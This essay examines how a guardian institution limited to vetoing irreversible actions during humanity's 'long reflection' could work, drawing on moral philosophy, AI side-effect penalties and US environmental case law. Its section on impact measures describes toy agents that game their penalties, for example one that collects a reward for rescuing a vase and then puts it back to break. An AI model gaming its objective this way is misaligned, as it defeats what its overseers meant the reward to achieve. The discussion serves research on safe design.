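# Designing a guardian that can only block irreversible actions during a period of reflection

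## Why a period of reflection might need a guardian with a narrow veto

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking steps it cannot undo. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed the idea at Oxford, and Ord set it out in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future. It is the second of his three phases, after humanity makes itself safe and before it acts on its conclusions. In a March 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*#72*), Ord explained this order by asking what humanity would do if it could act as a single agent. He said it would put out the fires and install alarms and sprinklers, then decide how to use its resources, and only then start using them.

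Ord calls the goal of the first phase existential security. An existential risk, in his usage, threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out. Existential security is a state in which that risk is low and stays low. Staying low is the demanding part, as *What is existential security*, a summary of Ord's account, shows. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity lasts only another 100 centuries on average. If each century's risk is instead a tenth smaller than the last (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the risks add up to 1% ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10%, so the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is above 90%. A steady risk would also do if it were tiny enough. One chance in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

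MacAskill's argument for waiting, even once humanity is safe, starts from moral error. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints a 2018 interview in which he brings up Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery, on the ground that some people's good lives depended on it. People today are probably making equally deep mistakes without noticing. Later generations can sometimes correct such a mistake while everyone lives on one planet, but there may be nobody in a position to correct it once people have carried it to other stars.

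*For A Deep Reflection*, a more recent essay in favor of the idea, sketches a cleaner example from population ethics. Under totalism, the value of a population is its total welfare. Under a critical-level view, the value depends on how far each life's welfare is above or below some threshold. If a region of space is filled with a trillion lives, each worth half a unit of welfare, its value is plus half a trillion under totalism but *minus* half a trillion under a critical-level view with a threshold of one unit. Anyone who settles that region before working out which theory is right is gambling on whether the result will be good or bad.

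Proposals for how long the thinking should take vary enormously. In the 2018 interview MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and later that year he spoke of perhaps a million years. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research center, gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years." Ord guesses centuries or more, with the Renaissance as a rough model, and longer still for a decision like settling other galaxies. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Long reflection* also lists Wei Dai's "thousands or millions of years." At the short end, *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that a few years of AI-assisted work might achieve more than humans could in 1,000.

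MacAskill is relaxed about a reflection period as long as 10,000 years because the future could last a billion, which is 100,000 times longer. The length is a bigger concern for someone designing an institution to last through that period. The institution could rely on its founders for five years, but to last 10,000 it would have to outlast everything they knew and run for about twice as long as writing has existed.

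Ord asks only that people be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape of what we are aiming at" before each bold and potentially irreversible action, meaning each one that could plausibly fix a substantial part of the future. Humanity doesn't have to finish its moral philosophy first. In the meantime, people can still build, trade, have children, do science and change their governments. The proposal assumes that only a fairly small class of actions has to wait.

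MacAskill has since proposed, in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, that we aim for "viatopia," an intermediate state of society from which a near-best future is within reach. He treats the long reflection as only one version of it. His provisional list of what such a state needs still includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, so the case for protecting open options doesn't depend on planning a ten-thousand-year reflection.

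### The problem of defectors

In July 2020 a forum reader called Sanjay asked MichaelA how anyone could stop actions with very long-run effects when some of them need only one actor. Sanjay thought a totalitarian world government could do it, but assumed that nobody had that in mind. MichaelA answered that a period of reflection requires preventing only actions that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes, but he didn't think anyone had a detailed account of how to prevent even those. He was encouraged that a civilization that had reached existential security would already have learned a good deal about restraining dangerous unilateral acts, since it could hardly have become secure otherwise.

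Space settlement is a case where one defector might be enough to limit everyone else's options. If a group launched self-replicating probes toward distant galaxies at close to the speed of light, and the probes had enough of a head start, nothing sent later could catch them. Because the universe is expanding, some of their destinations will also eventually be out of reach from Earth. The other eight or ten billion people could go on reflecting, but they would have less of the universe left to decide about.

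Many people would have reasons to act before the reflection ended. Some are already certain of their values and see no point in waiting, and opportunists would expect to gain more by moving early than by bargaining. Others might cooperate for a century and then defect when the debate turned against them. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the conversation about ideal futures is fairly calm for now, carried on mostly by philosophers and authors, but that it might become a fierce fight once people realize they could put their conclusions into practice.

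Actors can also defect without bad intentions. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future," in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He uses farming as a historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, and larger populations tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone ended up farming. Assadi argues that any of three things could, in principle, keep competition from deciding the future again: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so large that each community can ignore its rivals.

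If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, the probability that it does so is at least the probability that all three are missing. If each has a 50% chance of being missing, given that the earlier ones are missing, that minimum is ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%. The 50% figure is only an illustration (Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers), but the minimum gets close to zero only under very optimistic assumptions.

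### Protecting options by risky means

Stopping defectors takes power, and the measures that may be needed to keep humanity's options open could themselves close some of them for good. This danger is usually called lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. For example, an inspectorate able to find every hidden launch site could also use that ability to find dissidents. Enforcement also has to be harsher when people stand to gain more by defecting, so the danger from the enforcers grows along with the danger they exist to prevent.

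In passages from *The Precipice* that MichaelA quotes, Ord considers a principle of minimizing lock-in. He notes that some options, such as deliberate extinction, would destroy all the others, so perhaps the one thing to lock in is the principle itself. He finds this idea elegant but has some reservations, because any permanent constraint might rule out what would have turned out to be best. He prefers less absolute measures, such as delaying humanity's ability to choose the most drastic options or requiring a large supermajority for them, much as constitutions permit amendment but set a very high bar.

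According to a summary on the EA Forum, Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson object that getting existential risk close to zero will almost certainly take large, irreversible decisions about space, global governance and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions the reflection was supposed to examine. This objection to a neat sequence of phases seems sound, because humanity won't begin the reflection with every option intact. But protecting the remaining options could still be worthwhile, just as one rushed decision is no reason to rush the rest. The objection does imply that the guardian is itself one of the risky measures, and that its designers have to justify it as such.

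One response is to accept a strong protector and hope that it is wise. MacAskill, in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, says that many people who worry about existential risk favor an intense concentration of power. They reason that if many actors could each cause a catastrophe, perhaps just one actor, or very few, should steer the world through the dangerous years. He calls this "not an insane view" but rejects it because any single actor probably has the wrong moral outlook, even after reflecting. The routes to supreme power tend to select bad people (he mentions Stalin, Hitler and Mao). Once in power, they lose the ordinary pushback from equals that makes people revise their values. Such a protector might therefore keep the world safe but still ruin the reflection.

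### A body that can only say no

The guardian is an attempt to get some of the protection a ruler would provide without having a ruler. Its only power is to block irreversible actions while reflection goes on. Unlike a government, it can't command people, raise taxes, build things or choose goals for society. It could forbid the group with the probes from launching them, but it couldn't order the group to build something else, fund a competing expedition, or announce what the galaxies are for. It would normally have no say over a city's new hospital or a country's new voting system. In Assadi's scheme, it would be either a small part of a world government or a tool shared by coordinating powers.

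The best argument for giving the guardian only a narrow veto is that it leaves less power to abuse. Someone who captured the guardian could only block irreversible actions, and would not gain the army, treasury and school system that come with capturing a government. MacAskill's worry about the moral outlook of a single actor is much weaker here, because guardians with terrible values could not directly act on them. They could still do harm by selling their consent, or by refusing forever, which comes close to Hanson's fear of a regime of reflection that never ends.

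A narrow power should also be easier to audit than a broad one, such as a finance ministry's. Each veto is a separate event with a date, a target and a stated reason, so an outsider can check it against the mandate, the written statement of what the guardian may block and for how long. But a guardian can also show favoritism by not blocking its friends' projects, which leaves nothing to inspect unless the rules also require it to record what it examined and allowed.

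A narrow veto also lets the guardian stay neutral about values. It has to judge what people can undo, but not what is good, so utilitarians, Catholics and people who just want to be left alone could in principle all accept the same guardian.

But the guardian is only partly neutral. Although it doesn't choose humanity's ends, it somewhat favors cautious moral views, because a veto guards against harmful acts and does nothing about harmful omissions. In an essay that MichaelA excerpts, Lukas Gloor thinks that for views that prioritize preventing very bad futures, the risks from action are probably greater than the risks from inaction. People who hold such views have good reason to favor a guardian that can only block actions. Those who most fear that a wonderful future will never be built have less reason to, and will see each year of refusal as a loss.

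Even a narrow veto has to be enforceable against the strongest state or company, because a veto that either could ignore protects nothing. So a mandate one page long can still need enormous force behind it. This is a smaller form of the same paradox, and whether it is small enough depends on two doubts that any design has to answer.

It is unclear whether the word "irreversible" can limit the guardian's power. Under a strict enough reading, every action is irreversible because the past can't be changed, so the guardian could block anything and would in effect govern by veto. A looser reading misses things that matter. Ord told 80,000 Hours about a future in which humanity drifts along a bad path for millions of years and could turn back at any time, but never does. The guardian couldn't prevent this because no irreversible moment occurs for it to veto.

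The other doubt is who decides whether the guardian has overstepped. If the guardian decides, its limits are whatever it believes them to be. If another body decides, that body can allow any action by ruling that it falls outside the guardian's mandate, which makes that body the real guardian.

Nobody seems to have published a full blueprint for an institution like this, but parts of one exist. Ord proposes delays and supermajorities. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-run future, includes space governance and explicitly temporary commitments among its ideas for keeping options open. A commenter under *AI #161 Part 2: Every Debate on AI* imagines a single superintelligent system that enforces a few hard boundaries, especially against the creation of rivals, and otherwise leaves people a lot of freedom. None of these proposals includes a detailed mandate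 or an appeals procedure. The rest of the design has to come from precedents in law, economics and constitutional history created for other purposes.

Roughly in order, the designer has to define irreversibility tightly enough to limit the veto, including cases where damage builds up from reversible steps, work out when delay does more good than harm, and choose between single vetoes and agreed moratoria. The designer then has to design the veto itself, divide detection, judgment and enforcement, decide who settles disputes over the mandate, make the guardian's authority expire, and find out whether anyone could undo the guardian's founding.

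## Defining an irreversible action precisely enough to limit a veto

The guardian's veto is only as narrow as its mandate's definition of "irreversible". In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) raises the objection that every loss is irreversible because time runs one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, those hours are gone for good. If an oil project in Alaska is delayed five years, nobody can ever have that oil when it would otherwise have arrived. The Alaska example is more awkward for a guardian, because a veto also causes delay and so is irreversible too. A guardian told simply to prevent irreversible losses would violate its mandate with every veto.

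Sunstein thinks that environmentalists who worry about irreversibility have one of two narrower ideas in mind. One is lost flexibility. When people lack information, it can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open until they know more (economists call this option value). The other is the loss of something qualitatively distinctive, such as a species, which more of some other good doesn't really replace, though he doesn't mean that such things are infinitely valuable. He thinks flexibility fits climate change better and distinctiveness fits extinctions. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applies both ideas to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics, and describes some losses as "even unique."

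An action can be irreversible in one of these senses but not the other. Flooding a beautiful valley for a reservoir destroys something unique but hardly changes what humanity can do in the long run. A binding division of the galaxies among today's governments might destroy nothing tangible, yet remove most of the choices that the reflection was meant to inform. Flexibility is closer to the guardian's purpose and easier to turn into a rule, since Sunstein concedes that distinctiveness does not imply any particular policy. But people might conclude after reflecting that unique things matter most, and a guardian that had ignored every such loss would have prejudged that question.

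Scientists often leave "irreversible" undefined too. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 articles in which one or both concepts played a substantial role, and found that 74.7% gave no definition. They found a categorical sense, for changes like extinction that nothing can reverse, and a relative sense, for changes that won't reverse within some period people care about. They also call irreversibility a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses and considers whether each is purely descriptive. Any disapproval built into the word is a hazard in a mandate, because guardians who dislike a project will find it easy to see it as irreversible.

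### Reversible at what price?

The relative sense is central to a dispute about the long reflection. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argued that small, correlated choices routinely add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty, even if reversal is possible in principle. He argued that preventing all such change for centuries would require something that deserved to be called a world government. A reader on the EA Forum replied that a long reflection could allow many changes that are extremely hard to reverse and strictly prohibit only those that nobody could reverse even in principle.

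Hanson replied that whether a choice is irreversible depends on how much cost and coordination one allows for reversing it. If there were no limit on either, he wasn't sure that any choice would be irreversible "besides total extinction."

He is mostly right. With unlimited effort, people could revive a dead language from recordings, refreeze an ice sheet or overthrow a world dictatorship. Buhr and colleagues note that even the extinction of a species is less final than it was, if de-extinction technologies work as their developers claim. But there is at least one exception besides human extinction. Because the universe is expanding, nothing sent later can catch a probe that travels at nearly the speed of light and has a long enough head start. So a veto on changes that are irreversible in principle would be narrow, covering human extinction and a few other things, and it would not block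 a world dictatorship.

Counting every action that is costly to reverse as irreversible would make the definition too broad, since it would cover motorways, megacities and the worldwide use of English. The mandate can avoid this by stating how costly a reversal must be for an action to count. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree and judges it by how long the impacts last, how much it costs to revoke them, and how far something else can substitute for what is lost. People can at least argue about these quantities one at a time.

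Two recent papers on AI agents go further and specify who must be able to reverse an action. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is about pricing the risk of an agent's actions. An action counts as irreversible if it changes something on a designated list, such as a ledger or a legal commitment, and the agent can't reverse the change alone within the contract's time and cost limits. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) assigns the reversing to an authorized supervisor with a declared response budget. A group of agents stays reversible while the supervisor has some intervention that keeps the probability of a specified harm below a ceiling without pushing useful service below a floor. A service floor would also be useful for a guardian, because a change that humanity could undo only by ruining itself shouldn't count as reversible.

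### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, defines the danger as a drop in uncertainty, without mentioning reversal. A feature of humanity's long-run future becomes locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty about it before and significantly less afterward, with a much smaller set of possibilities that still have non-trivial probabilities. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours but still can't predict things like the weather. The paper's examples include human extinction and a scenario where many independent groups send colonization waves in different directions, after which global coordination is permanently infeasible.

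They considered Ord's definition, under which lock-in makes key aspects of the future "almost impossible to change," but rejected it because it depends on who can change what. That is hard to specify when, for example, someone has created beings that don't want certain changes. MacAskill has a similar worry in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Some of the cases he most wants the term to cover involve rulers who could change their minds and alter society at any time, but won't.

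This definition excludes Jones's tennis match, which is over forever but leaves the long-run future as uncertain as it was. It works much less well as a limit on a veto. MacAskill calls it the best definition he knows, but admits that it doesn't sharply separate lock-in from other lasting effects, because nobody has a precise test for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction. Suppose four long-run outcomes each have a 25% chance, and an action would raise one of them to 94% and cut the others to 2% each. If a "non-trivial" chance means one above 1%, all four outcomes still have one after the action, but with a 3% cutoff only one does. Both cutoffs seem reasonable, and the guardian's decision depends on which one it uses.

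As Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, the definition also doesn't distinguish a rash decision to make someone's current best guess permanent from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to changing its mind. Successful reflection would greatly reduce uncertainty about the future, so a guardian that applied the definition mechanically would have to veto the reflection's conclusions. The mandate therefore needs an exception for them, and someone has to judge whether a given conclusion qualifies.

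### Counting the futures that remain

AI safety researchers have had to be more exact, because they wanted a penalty that a machine could calculate for side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase because nobody told it not to. The main line of this work dates from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), which divides the penalty into a baseline state of the world and a measure of how far the result of an action departs from that baseline.

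These measures start from reachability. R(x; y) is how reachable state y is from state x under the best possible plan. Without discounting, it is the highest achievable probability of ever getting from x to y. With discounting, each step needed to get there multiplies the score by a factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.99 per year, a state that is certainly reachable in 10 years scores about 0.90, and one that takes 100 years scores about 0.37. Undiscounted reachability therefore corresponds to reversal in principle, and discounting is a crude way to penalize the time that reversal takes.

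The simplest measure is the unreachability of the baseline state, 1 − R(current; baseline), which is 0 if the agent can certainly get back to the baseline and 1 if it can't. Breaking one vase and breaking a hundred therefore both score 1, a fault that Krakovna and colleagues call magnitude insensitivity. They demonstrate it in a small grid world from an existing suite of AI safety tests, where an agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box to the side, from where it can push it back, or into a corner, where the box is stuck for good. Even after the sideways push, the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Both routes get the maximum penalty, so the agent has no reason to take the slightly longer, safer one.

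Their remedy, relative reachability, averages the loss over every state s in the set S of all possible states:

(1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Pushing the box into the corner now scores worse, because it puts many more states out of reach.

A small example, using undiscounted reachability, shows the improvement and its limits. The world starts in state A, which is also the baseline, and from there people can reach A, B, C and D. Act X makes it impossible to return to A but leaves B, C and D within reach. Act Y leaves only D within reach.

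| Measure and description | Act X | Act Y |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability of A | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, four states | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Relative reachability, A split into three variants | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Relative reachability, D split into four variants | 1/7 | 3/7 |

The first two rows show the improvement, since Y closes off three times as much as X and now scores three times as high. The third row describes A as three slightly different states, all reachable at the start, so X now destroys three states out of six and Y destroys five. The last row adds the extra detail to D instead, and both scores fall. Neither act has changed, only the description of the states. If the guardian could veto anything that scored at least 1/2, it would have to allow X under the original description but could block it once A was split into three. It could also block Y until the applicants described D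 in enough detail.

So whoever chooses the description makes a value judgment, even if the arithmetic afterward is mechanical. Measuring the size of physical changes doesn't avoid that judgment, because a large change can matter less than a small one. Naiff and Goel's review *Low-impact agency* (2023) discusses an AI that notices its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes the same point with a chemical plant that has to minimize the mass of its waste. The plant might use a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste instead of one that produces more waste that is harmless.

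Attainable utility, a measure that grew out of relative reachability, replaces states with goals. It compares how well the best plan could achieve each goal from the baseline and from the current state, then averages the absolute differences. Someone still has to choose the goals. Because the differences are absolute, a gain in ability counts as much as a loss. A company that doubled its capacity to do almost anything would score high even if it had closed off no options, so a guardian using this measure would in effect limit power as well as irreversibility.

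Both measures also depend on whose abilities they track. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AI work usually counts the agent's own options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how an AI assistant may steadily reduce a bystander's influence over what happens while every state stays reachable through the actions of others. A reachability measure will not detect this loss. A world empire that kept every option open for its emperor would pass the same test. For a guardian, the relevant futures have to be ones that people broadly can still bring about, and these are harder to calculate.

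*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight on the attainable-utility penalty with one that adjusts during use, and gives formal guarantees on the rate of violations. This is unlikely to help much in the guardian's hardest cases, where even a single violation may be unacceptable.

### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline also causes faults, even when it is the obvious one, the starting state. This baseline resembles a maxim in environmental ethics from the philosopher Holmes Rolston III, cited by Buhr and colleagues, that people shouldn't disturb an ecosystem in a way that stops them from restoring it. Krakovna and colleagues tested the baseline in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that has to keep the starting state reachable has a reason to take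 the dish off the belt. They call this fault interference. The problem is worse for a guardian, because once anyone alive at the founding has died, nobody can restore the world of that day. Its unreachability then stays at 1 whatever anyone does next, so the guardian could block any action.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. It removes the reason to interfere, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But it can produce offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own good work. In another toy world, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that will break if it stays on a moving belt. If the rescue counts as a departure from the baseline, where the vase breaks, the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

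The stepwise inaction baseline is what would happen if the agent skipped only its latest action. This suits a veto, which makes the agent skip that action. In Krakovna and colleagues' grid-world experiments, this baseline avoided both interference and offsetting. It also avoided magnitude insensitivity when combined with relative reachability or attainable utility. Plain unreachability failed the box test with every baseline, so that failure comes from the measure.

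The stepwise baseline still has problems. Putting a vase on a moving belt does no damage until later, so one has to project what would happen with and without the action and compare the results. Lindner and colleagues add that inaction isn't always safe. If a car's driver does nothing on a highway, the car crashes, and if a guardian blocks a mission to deflect an asteroid, the asteroid could hit. They also describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it, but the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Naiff and Goel suggest comparing whole plans over a set window instead of single actions. A guardian could then give applicants credit for a cleanup they had credibly committed to. The stepwise baseline also resets after each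 action, so it can miss damage that builds up gradually.

Running two worlds forward brings back a version of Sunstein's objection, because by this test almost every action changes the far future irreversibly. Naiff and Goel note that lifting a finger can, through the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. Lindner and colleagues, following earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein, recommend comparing probabilities instead of two specific histories. Lifting a finger then hardly matters, because it changes which future happens without making any broad kind of future predictably more likely. Finnveden and colleagues get the same result from their definition of lock-in.

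### Four hard cases

Whether the launch of a self-replicating probe is irreversible depends largely on the engineering. A radio signal travels at the speed of light and can catch a slightly slower probe. If the probe travels at 99% of light speed and the recall signal leaves one year after it, the signal arrives 99 years later (ignoring the expansion of space). Launching a probe with a reliable receiver is therefore reversible for a while, though anything the probe has already built may not be. Only a faster craft, sent soon enough, could stop a probe without a receiver. The launch may also be lock-in if the probe settles every system it reaches, but a probe that only takes photographs closes off almost no options, even once it is beyond recall.

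The definitions disagree about extinction in a different way. If a rare beetle dies out, the loss is categorical and, in Sunstein's second sense, distinctive, but the long-run future of civilization is about as uncertain as before. A guardian that blocked only lock-in would therefore allow the extinction. Under Verbruggen's substitutability criterion, whether the loss is irreversible depends on whether one cares about the beetle itself or its function. Human extinction is irreversible under every definition, although MacAskill thinks some uncertainty about the long-run future would remain. He puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilization at more than 50% if most other mammals survived, and the chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos at around 50% if no other species did rebuild it.

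A published discovery is harder to classify. Undoing the publication of a recipe for a dangerous pathogen would require destroying every copy and silencing everyone who has read it, yet relative reachability may give the publication a low score. The measure counts only losses, and a discovery mostly adds to what people can do. It also assumes the best possible plan, under which nobody ever makes the pathogen, so every good future stays reachable. Attainable utility would register the new abilities, but it would also register those from a cheap vaccine. The lock-in definition can distinguish the two, but the guardian would have to forecast how people will use the knowledge, and do so before publication, when it has the least evidence.

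The last case is a change to one's own values. MacAskill imagines a future in which people can edit their beliefs and preferences, and a religious zealot chooses to have unshakable certainty. In principle this is reversible, since a second edit would restore the old mind, but the zealot will never want to make it. A reachability test therefore classes the edit as reversible, because it measures what someone could do and not, as the lock-in test does, what they probably will do. But one private believer doesn't determine humanity's future, and a veto over what individuals do to their own minds would be extremely intrusive. It seems more sensible to let the guardian act only where such edits would fix the values of whole populations or of people with great power, and even then it would be making a prediction about politics.

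### A list, a threshold or a standard

A mandate can be a closed list of the only actions the guardian may block, which might include launching self-replicating craft without a means of recall. This is the tightest limit available, because anyone can check a veto against the list. The list's writers can also decide in advance which permanent actions are important enough to include. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, scores permanence separately from the sensitivity of the target, so permanently deleting unimportant cache files scores high on the first and low on the second. But a list covers only what its writers thought of. A list from 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and a guardian might have to last much longer than the time since then.

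A measured threshold can cover actions that nobody foresaw. Buhr and colleagues quote one from the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which a changed state is irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the timescale of interest. The IPCC's previous assessment compared the recovery time with the time the change had taken. Suppose loggers clear a forest in one year and it takes 60 years to grow back. The clearing is irreversible under the older definition, but not under the newer one if the timescale of interest is a century.

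The timescale of interest for a guardian might be the length of the reflection. A change that takes 500 years to heal would then count as irreversible during a five-year reflection but reversible during a 10,000-year one, so the guardian could block more actions during the shorter reflection. Designers could instead set the timescale independently of the reflection's length. Buhr and colleagues mention two influential climate studies that distinguish a political horizon of under 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

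Thresholds can also be graded. *POLAR* (2026), a system for preventing harmful actions by AI agents that use software tools, gives full credit to an action with an exact inverse. An action that someone can only compensate for gets reduced credit, with a deduction for whatever the compensation fails to restore. Reversibility that depends on a condition counts only while the condition holds, and permanently using something up gets no credit. This works for refunds and bookings because programmers can list every tool and its inverse. Nobody has such a list for civilization, and the example with states A to D shows how easily a change of description can move an act across a threshold.

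An open standard would say something like "no action may permanently close off a substantial part of humanity's future." This wording covers new inventions and states the guardian's purpose. But Turner and Hartzell argue in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that the precautionary principle, a standard of much the same kind, is vague and ambiguous in all its forms. Courts have made such wording workable, especially in environmental law, by building up interpretations over time. Much of the guardian's mandate would in practice consist of such interpretations, and whoever supplied them would control the scope of the veto.

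The safest arrangement is probably to let the guardian block an action only if it is on a list and also meets a measured threshold. The threshold would specify who must be able to reverse the action, how quickly and at what cost. The open standard would then serve only as a ground for allowing an action that meets both tests but plainly doesn't threaten the future. A guardian could still misjudge the measurements, but it couldn't invent a new category of forbidden acts. It also couldn't block a truly new danger until some other body added it to the list, which could be too late if the technology is fast enough.

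## Borrowing tests from environmental law

American judges have been deciding what counts as irreversible since the 1970s, usually in cases about a single lease, dam or timber sale. Congress had used the word in two environmental statutes without defining it, and the judges had no theory of reversibility to work from.

The older statute is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it has to write an environmental impact statement. The original wording, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, required the statement to list "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that the action would involve. In 2023, Congress narrowed this requirement to commitments of "Federal resources." A guardian's rules couldn't use the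 newer wording, because the options it protects don't belong to any one government.

An agency has to report its irretrievable commitments, but it can still make them. The report is useful only if it comes before the decision, so courts had to work out exactly when a commitment happens. Their answer is more useful to a guardian than the reporting duty is.

### Giving away the power to refuse

The clearest answer is in *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In 1980 the Forest Service received applications for oil and gas leases in the Palisades, a roadless area in the national forests of Idaho and Wyoming. It recommended granting them without an impact statement. On about 80% of the land, which it classed as highly sensitive, the lease barred the company from occupying the surface without the Forest Service's specific approval. On the rest,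 about 28,000 acres, the company still needed approval before it disturbed the ground, but the government could only attach conditions to limit the damage and couldn't refuse a drilling permit.

The Sierra Club sued over leasing anywhere in the Palisades without an impact statement, and lost in the trial court. It appealed only over the 28,000 acres, conceding that the government could still keep companies off the sensitive land. The government replied that signing a lease disturbs no soil, that few leases lead to exploration and even fewer to production, and that it would study the effects once a company proposed a well. The appeals court dismissed the claim that few leases lead to exploration as "a prophecy" that exploration would be mostly fruitless. That defense is weak even if the claim is true, because some drilling becomes likely when there are many leases. If companies hold 100 leases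 and each has an independent 5% chance of leading to drilling, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

At the hearing, the government's lawyer said there was "a very fine line between preclusion and strict control." The court based its decision on that distinction. The government committed itself to allowing some drilling when it signed leases that let it control drilling but not prevent it. The court said the government could lawfully write the impact statement before leasing, or wait if it kept the power to block all activity until a company submitted specific plans and to refuse those plans if the consequences were unacceptable.

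The Forest Service had defined the sensitive land as land that exploration would irreversibly alter. Somewhat oddly, leasing that land was not an irretrievable commitment, while leasing the less fragile land was. The test depends on who can still refuse, and very little on how much the land would be damaged.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, drew the same distinction for leases in Montana's national forests in *Conner v. Burford* (1988). Later that year, in *Bob Marshall Alliance v. Hodel*, the court applied it to Deep Creek, a 42,000-acre area of Montana mountains. A lease is a commitment unless it "absolutely prohibits surface disturbance" without specific government approval. Although the test was clear, the judges couldn't tell from the record which of the Deep Creek leases passed. Some had the strict clause for part of the land and a weaker one for the rest,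 so the court sent the question back to the trial judge.

The general rule is that an act is irreversible when it gives away the power to say no later. This turns Sunstein's idea of lost flexibility into something a clerk could check by reading the lease, permit or launch plan to see whether someone can still refuse at each later stage. The clerk doesn't have to count reachable states or forecast the far future. If a company wants to build a factory for self-replicating probes, the factory can go ahead as long as the guardian can still refuse every launch. But if the terms allow the guardian to regulate launches and not to forbid them, approving the factory is the point of commitment.

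The rule has some serious gaps, though. After the company has spent $5 billion and hired 40,000 people, the guardian has the same legal right to refuse a launch as on the first day, but using it is far harder. Like the reachability measures, the rule also fails to catch the edit made by the zealot who removes all doubt, because the zealot keeps the power to reverse it but will never do so. On its own the rule is also much too broad, since anyone who sells a house gives up the power to refuse the buyer. NEPA avoids that problem by covering only significant effects, and a guardian would need a similar threshold. Finally, because the rule is applied to one decision at a time, it can miss cumulative effects, which agencies have had more freedom to leave out since the Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision in 2025.

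The Deep Creek judges partly dealt with the first gap. They held that even the leases with the strict clause were unlawful, because the government had never seriously considered issuing no leases at all. They reasoned that conflicts over how to use a place "may exist well before" anyone makes an irretrievable commitment, and that a lease makes everything that follows possible. A guardian could copy this by requiring applicants to compare alternatives, including doing nothing, long before it would consider a veto. This requirement is a light burden, and it applies while little would be lost by refusing.

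The courts also held that keeping the power to refuse isn't always enough. NEPA lets an agency that keeps its veto wait for better information, but the Endangered Species Act required federal biologists to assess the whole chain from leasing to production at the start, using the best information they had, even though nobody had yet proposed a well. Waiting is probably better when the information will improve and the reviewers will still be willing to refuse. It is doubtful that a guardian will stay willing to refuse a company that grows more powerful each year.

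### Standing still during a review

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 also has a rule that comes closer to a guardian's veto. Federal agencies may not carry out, fund or authorize actions that are likely to jeopardize a listed species, and they must consult the federal wildlife services about actions that might. As the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains, section 7(d) applies once formal consultation starts. Until it ends, neither the agency nor a company seeking a permit may make any "irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that might rule out the alternatives. NEPA uses almost the same wording, but section 7(d) makes it a temporary prohibition. People can keep surveying, designing and negotiating during the consultation.

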